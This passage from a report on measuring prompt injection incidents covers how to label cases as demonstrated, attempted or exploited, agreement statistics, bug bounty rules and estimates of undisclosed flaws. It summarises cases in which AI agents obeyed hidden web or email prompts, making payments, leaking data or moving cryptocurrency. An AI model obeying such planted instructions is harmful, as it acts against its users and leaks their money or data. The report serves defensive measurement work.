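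Zscaler then built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit, and ran it on the site with 26 models, four of which paid. A second site impersonated the cryptocurrency tracker DeBank. Two of the 26 models judged the fake site legitimate in at least one test, but none did when they could also see the real site. The tests ran in a sandbox with no real money, though the company calls the results "measurable real-world impact". In a dataset, the payment scam counts as an attempt that worked "only in tests".

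The running-shoe site in one of Unit 42's twelve cases is also on Zscaler's list of sites linked to the payment scam, so a compiler who counted both findings would count one operation twice.

### How retellings change the label

Secondary sources often report an attempt as a success. Rescana, a security company, describes "confirmed" cryptocurrency payments traced to these campaigns, although Zscaler doesn't connect the payments to them. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that the campaigns caused financial losses and that "the harm is realized".

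The same thing happened to Unit 42's findings. AgentGuard's *Web-based indirect prompt injection in agent browsing* (2026), an entry in a security tracker, lists "observed outcomes" in which agents sent their users' data to an attacker. Unit 42's report describes what the planted text was meant to do but doesn't document any agent doing it.

The OECD monitor also classifies demonstrations as incidents. For example, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) classifies flaws in Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce as an incident, although the company Capsule Security discovered them and the page names no victim.

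A labeler should never raise a label based only on a retelling. If a secondary source reports a success that the original account doesn't, the labeler should look for the secondary source's evidence, such as a victim's statement, and leave the label unchanged if there is none.

### Eight records with labels

The next table applies the scheme to eight cases. Public evidence shows hostile use against real targets in the first five. This classification is based on conduct in the Cline case and treats pages on the open web as aimed at any agent that might visit them.

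| Record | Who acted | Whose system | Did the model follow? | Documented harm | Who attests | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, 2026 | Unknown person, motive disputed | Cline's, without permission | Yes, inferred | Unwanted software in about 4,000 downloads | Cline, a public log, researchers | Exploited |
| Grok and Bankrbot, 2026 | Hostile user | Someone else's wallet | Yes | Tokens worth $155,000 to $200,000, mostly returned | The developer, the blockchain | Exploited |
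| Fake Python library, 2026 | Hostile party | Any visiting agent | Only in tests | None tied to an agent | Zscaler | Attempted |
| Scam advertisement, 2025 | Hostile party | Ad-review systems | Unknown | None | Unit 42 | Attempted |
| Amazon Q extension, 2025 | Hostile party | Amazon's and its users' | No, the prompt never ran | None to customers | AWS | Attempted |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Researchers | Microsoft's product, in a test | Only in tests | None | Aim Labs, Microsoft | Demonstrated |
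| ClawdBot add-on, 2026 | Researcher | 16 strangers' computers | Yes | None | The researcher | Demonstrated |
| Meta's support chatbot, 2026 | Hostile party | Other people's accounts | Unclear whether it had contrary instructions | Account takeovers | Meta, the press | Unknown |

A record labelled "unknown" can still be important. The Instagram takeovers in the last row did more documented harm than most of the other cases, and the only doubt is whether they count as prompt injection.

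### What "no known exploitation" is worth

Many disclosures end with an assurance that nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. How much this means depends on whether anyone would have noticed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that criminals used a certain flaw. If victims would detect and report an attack 90% of the time, then silence lowers that chance to about 1%. If they would do so only 5% of the time, it becomes

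(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.095,

or 9.5%, so the silence has told us almost nothing.

For prompt injection, the lower detection rate may often be more realistic. An assistant that obeys a hostile email uses the same account and tools as when it obeys its owner. If a company logged only the assistant's actions, a theft might appear as opening a message and then loading a web address, which the assistant does routinely. To recognize the attack, an investigator also needs the text the model read before it acted.

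Both exploited cases above left unusually good public evidence. GH Archive preserved the title of the deleted Cline issue, and the Grok attack involved public posts and a public blockchain. A similar theft from a private inbox would leave neither kind of record.

An honest assurance can also be wrong, as in the Cline case. On February 11, 2026, the company told Khan that it had checked every release from December 21 to February 9, found none that it hadn't authorized, and replaced all its publishing keys. The check seems to have been correct, but Cline had deleted the wrong key, and on February 17 someone used the exposed one to publish version 2.3.0. Anyone who had labelled the record "not exploited" on February 11 would have been wrong, since the attacker had probably stolen the key by then.

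Catalogs should store a claim of "no known exploitation" as a dated statement rather than a fact about the flaw, and record who made it and what they examined. A vendor that runs an assistant on its own servers may be able to search its logs for the attack, but the maker of an installed tool usually can't see what the model read on a customer's computer. If whoever made the claim had no logs to search, the record should still list exploitation as "unknown".

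### Checking that two people agree

Even with written rules, two people will label some records differently. To find out how often, they can label the same sample independently and compare the results. The percentage of matching labels is misleading when one label is very common, because two people who both wrote "demonstrated" on almost everything would agree most of the time without reading carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

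κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of records on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

Suppose that Ana and Ben each label 100 records:

| | Ben: demonstrated | Ben: attempted | Ben: exploited | Ben: unknown | Ana's total |
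|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: demonstrated | 74 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 80 |
| Ana: attempted | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Ana: exploited | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Ana: unknown | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Ben's total | 82 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 100 |

They agree on 74 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 82 records, so *p*ₒ is 0.82. To get the chance agreement, multiply their two shares for each label and add the results:

*p*ₑ = 0.80 × 0.82 + 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.03 + 0.06 × 0.05 ≈ 0.67.

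Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67), or about 0.45. By a common rule of thumb, this is "moderate" agreement, much less impressive than the raw 82%. With only 100 records, the estimate is also very uncertain, and kappa could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.7.

The "exploited" label needs a separate review because it is rare and readers care about it most. Ana and Ben had similar totals, four and three, but agreed on only two of the five records that at least one of them marked "exploited". Both should review every such record, even if the rest of the dataset gets only a sample check.

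Calculating kappa separately for each of the five questions helps show which labelling rules are unclear. If Ana and Ben agree on whether the model obeyed but not on who was hostile, they need a clearer rule about hostility. They should then test the new rule on fresh records, because they will remember their discussion of the old ones.

However, agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. If Ana and Ben both relied on the OECD's summary of the fake Python library, they would both wrongly label it "exploited".

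## Estimating what never reaches the public record

A compiler can only label findings that someone has published. Findings about prompt injection stay private in at least five ways:

| Route | What happens | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | The vendor's staff find a flaw and repair it | The vendor |
| Quiet fix | The vendor changes a hosted product on its own servers and announces nothing | The vendor, sometimes a researcher |
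| Bounty report | The vendor accepts or closes a report, and the researcher doesn't publish | The vendor and the researcher |
| Customer incident | An attack hits a company whose contracts keep the details confidential | The customer, perhaps the vendor |
| Rejected report | The vendor rules a finding out of scope, and the researcher drops it | The vendor and the researcher |

The flaws that vendors fix without disclosing them are mostly less severe. Microsoft issues CVEs for flaws that require customers to act and for critical flaws in its cloud services, so a less severe flaw that it fixes on its own servers may not get one. EchoLeak required no action from customers, but Microsoft rated it critical, which is probably why it has a CVE.

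Rejected reports may be the least likely to stay private, because their researchers have no payment to lose by publishing. For example, Lumia Security's finding about login tokens, described earlier, became an ATLAS case study even though Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports.

### Which prompt injections earn a bounty

In a bug bounty program, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its products. The program's rules influence what researchers look for and when they can publish.

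Google opened a dedicated bug bounty program for its AI products in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope. However, the program does cover attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data without the user's approval, as serious prompt injections do. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a conference poster by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, lists data theft and "rogue actions" caused by indirect prompt injection among the flaws covered.

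Google pays bounties based on what an injection does to a victim. If an injection only makes a chatbot write something it shouldn't, Google treats it as a content problem. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google asks people to report such problems through the product's feedback tool, so they probably don't appear in any bounty total.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of Copilot, has similar limits. It offers $250 to $30,000, but generally not for injections that affect only the attacker or for attempts to extract the chatbot's built-in instructions. The student who got Bing Chat to disclose its instructions in 2023 would probably earn nothing under these rules, although the AI Incident Database lists the case as an incident.

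Microsoft may also refuse to pay for types of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations", which could exclude some of the most common weaknesses. The program's award table has rows for "Information Disclosure" and "Inference Manipulation" but none for prompt injection, so even Microsoft might have to reread the reports to count prompt injection cases.

The reward for a finding can also depend on when someone reports it. From February 17 to March 18, 2026, Microsoft offered participants in its Zero Day Quest hacking event up to $30,000 for flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product affected by EchoLeak. Outside such events, a finding may still qualify for Microsoft's standard award of at most $5,000. A cluster of Copilot disclosures in the following months might reflect the event rather than a decline in the product's security.

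A count of rewarded reports would include only one of two prompt injection attacks reported in Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. The first, which Willison described in November 2025, could steal credentials such as the keys to a cloud account. Google had flagged the report as "intended behavior", and its page for bug hunters already listed data theft and code execution through Antigravity's browser agent as known issues, which made them ineligible for a reward. The second, described by CyberScoop, got around Antigravity's Secure Mode, a setting meant to restrict what the agent can do. The security company Pillar Security reported it on January 6, and Google fixed it on February 28 and paid a bounty.

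Public pressure can also affect what a vendor discloses. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* explains that Google based Antigravity on code licensed from Windsurf, and that Antigravity still had flaws Rehberger had reported to Windsurf in May 2025. Google began listing the problems publicly after researchers started reporting them.

Two companies can also each treat a flaw as the other's responsibility. Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, but in the Lumia case, OpenAI replied that it was up to Microsoft to fix the behavior. A researcher may not be able to tell whether an injection worked because of the model or because of the product built around it.

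### What researchers may publish

Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated on November 20, 2026, require researchers who want a bounty to keep their submissions confidential until the flaw is fixed. This rules out conference papers before the fix. Afterward, researchers can describe the work in general terms but must withhold detailed attack code for another 30 days. Anyone who breaks these rules may have to return the bounty.

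Under Microsoft's terms, a researcher who sets a deadline for the fix also gives up the bounty. Many security researchers use deadlines to keep a vendor from delaying indefinitely, and Rehberger's August 2025 series included flaws that were still unfixed after 90 or 120 days. Some of the flaws that take longest to fix may therefore be missing from public catalogs because the researchers who found them are still waiting for a fix rather than giving up the bounty.

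Microsoft's researchers followed a similar schedule with the flaw they found in Claude Code GitHub Action, publishing it a month after Anthropic's fix. Anyone compiling a dataset during that month would have found no public account of the flaw from Microsoft, although both companies knew about it. Any catalog of disclosures will therefore undercount recent months, and its compiler should expect to add entries for them later.

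### Why bounty totals don't measure the gap

Companies publish some bounty totals, but these count different things:

| Company and period | Reports | Paid | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | About 150 | $55,000 | Reports received about AI products |
| Google, April 2025 | More than 70 | Over $400,000 | Reports filed at one AI hacking event in Tokyo |
| Microsoft, July 2025 to June 2026 | 2,531 | Over $20 million | Eligible reports about all products |

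The first row comes from MediaPost, the second from Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, and the third from eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). None of these sources includes a number for prompt injection.

Google paid about $370 per AI report in 2024 and around $5,700 per report in Tokyo. The Tokyo event was by invitation, so the participants were probably more skilled, and Google may have offered higher rewards. The higher average is therefore not evidence that its products became less secure. The totals are also hard to reconcile, since the first two rows add up to at least $455,000, but in October 2025 SecurityWeek put Google's rewards for AI flaws to date at "more than $430,000". Google may have counted some of the rewards differently.

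Microsoft's bug bounty totals changed partly because the company changed its rules. Microsoft (2025) reported paying $17 million to 344 researchers the year before, and the number of researchers has since risen to 562. According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, Microsoft began paying for some flaws that no earlier program covered, which led to more than 300 additional reports and over $800,000 in awards.

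AI tools have also made the number of reports a worse measure of the number of flaws. Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty program after a surge in automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Reports to that program might then fall sharply even if the software had as many flaws as before.

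Subtracting public records from these totals does not give the number of unpublished prompt injections. ATLAS has only six prompt injection records dated 2024, for all companies together, while Google alone received about 150 AI reports that year. But those reports covered AI bugs of every kind, and some were probably duplicates or mistakes. Only one in six, or about 25, led to important improvements, and there is no way to tell how many of those involved prompt injection. ATLAS also leaves out many findings that are already public.

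### Attack success rates

AI developers publish some internal test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For prompt injection, the result is often an attack success rate, the share of attempted injections that the model followed. Readers can use these rates to compare models on the same test, but can't convert them into a number of flaws.

Suppose a company tries 1,000 injections on a model and ten succeed, a rate of 1%. Those ten could reveal ten separate weaknesses or one weakness that the testers hit ten times. The rate also depends on which attacks the testers chose. If they replaced half the prompts with old ones that no longer work, the rate would fall without any change to the model.

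A low rate can also be less reassuring than it looks. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one wording may resist similar ones, but attackers can also learn from their failures.

Another difference is that the system card gives a rate for a model, while a catalog record usually concerns a product with particular tools and permissions. The same model could be in a chatbot that can only answer questions and in an assistant that can send email. An injection that the model follows 1% of the time might do nothing in the chatbot and leak private files from the assistant. A catalog could therefore list no flaws for the chatbot and several for the assistant, even though they use the same model.

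### Private sharing and missing logs

Some information about attacks circulates privately. In September 2024, MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing, through which trusted contributors exchange protected and anonymized data about real incidents. The data can cover the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the attack was detected. Colter and colleagues compare AI Incident Sharing to a program for sharing aviation safety data.

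Anonymity probably persuades some companies to contribute, but it makes incidents harder to count. A member who reads that an unnamed company's email assistant leaked files may be unable to tell whether this is a public case. Two contributors could also describe the same attack, one as the customer and the other as the vendor. Adding MITRE's private records to a public total could therefore count the same event two or three times.

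Even a company that wants to share an incident may not know why it happened. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators need three kinds of information: logs of what the agent read and did, documentation of the system, and details of the tools it used. In their example, EchoLeak, public information doesn't show whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or recognized them as hostile and followed them anyway. The two causes could require different fixes, and without the logs outsiders can't judge whether Microsoft's fix addressed the actual cause.

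Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies include redacted logs in incident reports and keep complete ones for investigators. But companies often don't keep logs for long. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for no storage. If such a customer discovers a theft and kept no logs of its own, the evidence that an injection caused it may be gone. The event could then enter a catalog as an unexplained data leak.

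Regulators could eventually fill part of this gap. The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and a regulator can combine reports from different companies. But Ezell and colleagues expect investigations that use confidential data to stay restricted to a few parties. They suggest releasing part of the data or reporting regularly on trends.

### Estimating from overlapping lists

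There is a standard way to estimate how many items two incomplete lists have both missed. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see how many of the next catch have marks. With catalogs, the first list takes the place of the marked fish, and the second list is the next catch. The estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of flaws on the two lists and *m* is the number on both.

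Suppose that one catalog has 40 prompt injection flaws, another has 60, and 20 are on both. The second catalog has found half of the flaws in the first. If it has also found half of all the flaws, its 60 imply a total of

40 × 60 / 20 = 120.

The two catalogs contain 80 different flaws between them (40 + 60 − 20), so an estimated 40 more are missing from both. This estimate is imprecise because the lists are so short. Even if every assumption behind the method held, the true total could plausibly be from about 95 to 170.

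The calculation also depends on correct matching. If the compiler missed five of the 20 matches, *m* would be 15 and the estimate would rise to 160. Matching errors that change a simple count by a few percent can change this estimate much more.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the lists are independent, meaning that a flaw's presence on one doesn't make it more or less likely to be on the other. Catalogs often copy each other. AVID imports CVEs, and genai-incidents imports records from most of the catalogs described in earlier sections. The next table shows what would happen if the second catalog in the example copied records from the first:

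| Records copied | First list | Second list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 120 |
| 10 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 93 |
| 20 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 80 |

In the last row, the second catalog has copied everything it lacked from the first. The estimate equals the 80 flaws already known, as if none were missing, although nobody has found any new ones. A compiler can reduce this error by first removing records that one catalog took from the other, but only if the dataset shows where each record came from.

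Removing copies doesn't make the lists fully independent, because catalogs all tend to include the famous flaws. If two catalogs each had an 80% chance of including each of 40 famous flaws and a 10% chance of including each of 200 obscure ones, each would have about 52 flaws, and they would share about 28. The method would give a total of roughly 98, when the true number is 240. Most of the shared records would be famous flaws, which would make both catalogs look far more complete than they are.

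Catalogs with different selection rules cause the opposite error. ATLAS has 27 prompt injection records, and GCVE's copy of the CWE-1427 class has 19 CVEs. Only three of the ATLAS records cite a CVE, and one of those, EchoLeak, isn't in the class. The estimate would be about 257 if the two lists shared two flaws and 513 if they shared one. If they shared none, there would be no estimate. Neither figure would be a sensible estimate of the number of prompt injection flaws, because the small overlap mostly reflects the lists' different rules.

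The method also can't account for findings that had no chance of being on either list. If Microsoft's testers found and quietly repaired 1,000 flaws in Copilot, *n*₁, *n*₂ and *m* would all stay the same, so the estimate would too. The 40 missing flaws in the first example are ones that a catalog could have included but didn't. They might be in an obscure blog post or a vendor's notice that nobody indexed. A third public catalog can help a statistician correct for copying, but not for flaws that companies never disclose.

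A vendor could use the same method on its private records. If its own testers found 30 prompt injection flaws in one product over a year and outside researchers reported 20, with six found by both groups, the estimate would be 30 × 20 / 6 = 100 flaws, of which the company would know about 44. Vendors have already done much of the matching, because they have to identify duplicates to decide whom to pay, and they could publish the three numbers without describing any flaw. The estimate would probably still be too low if the testers and the outside researchers used the same AI tools, because they would tend to find the same flaws.
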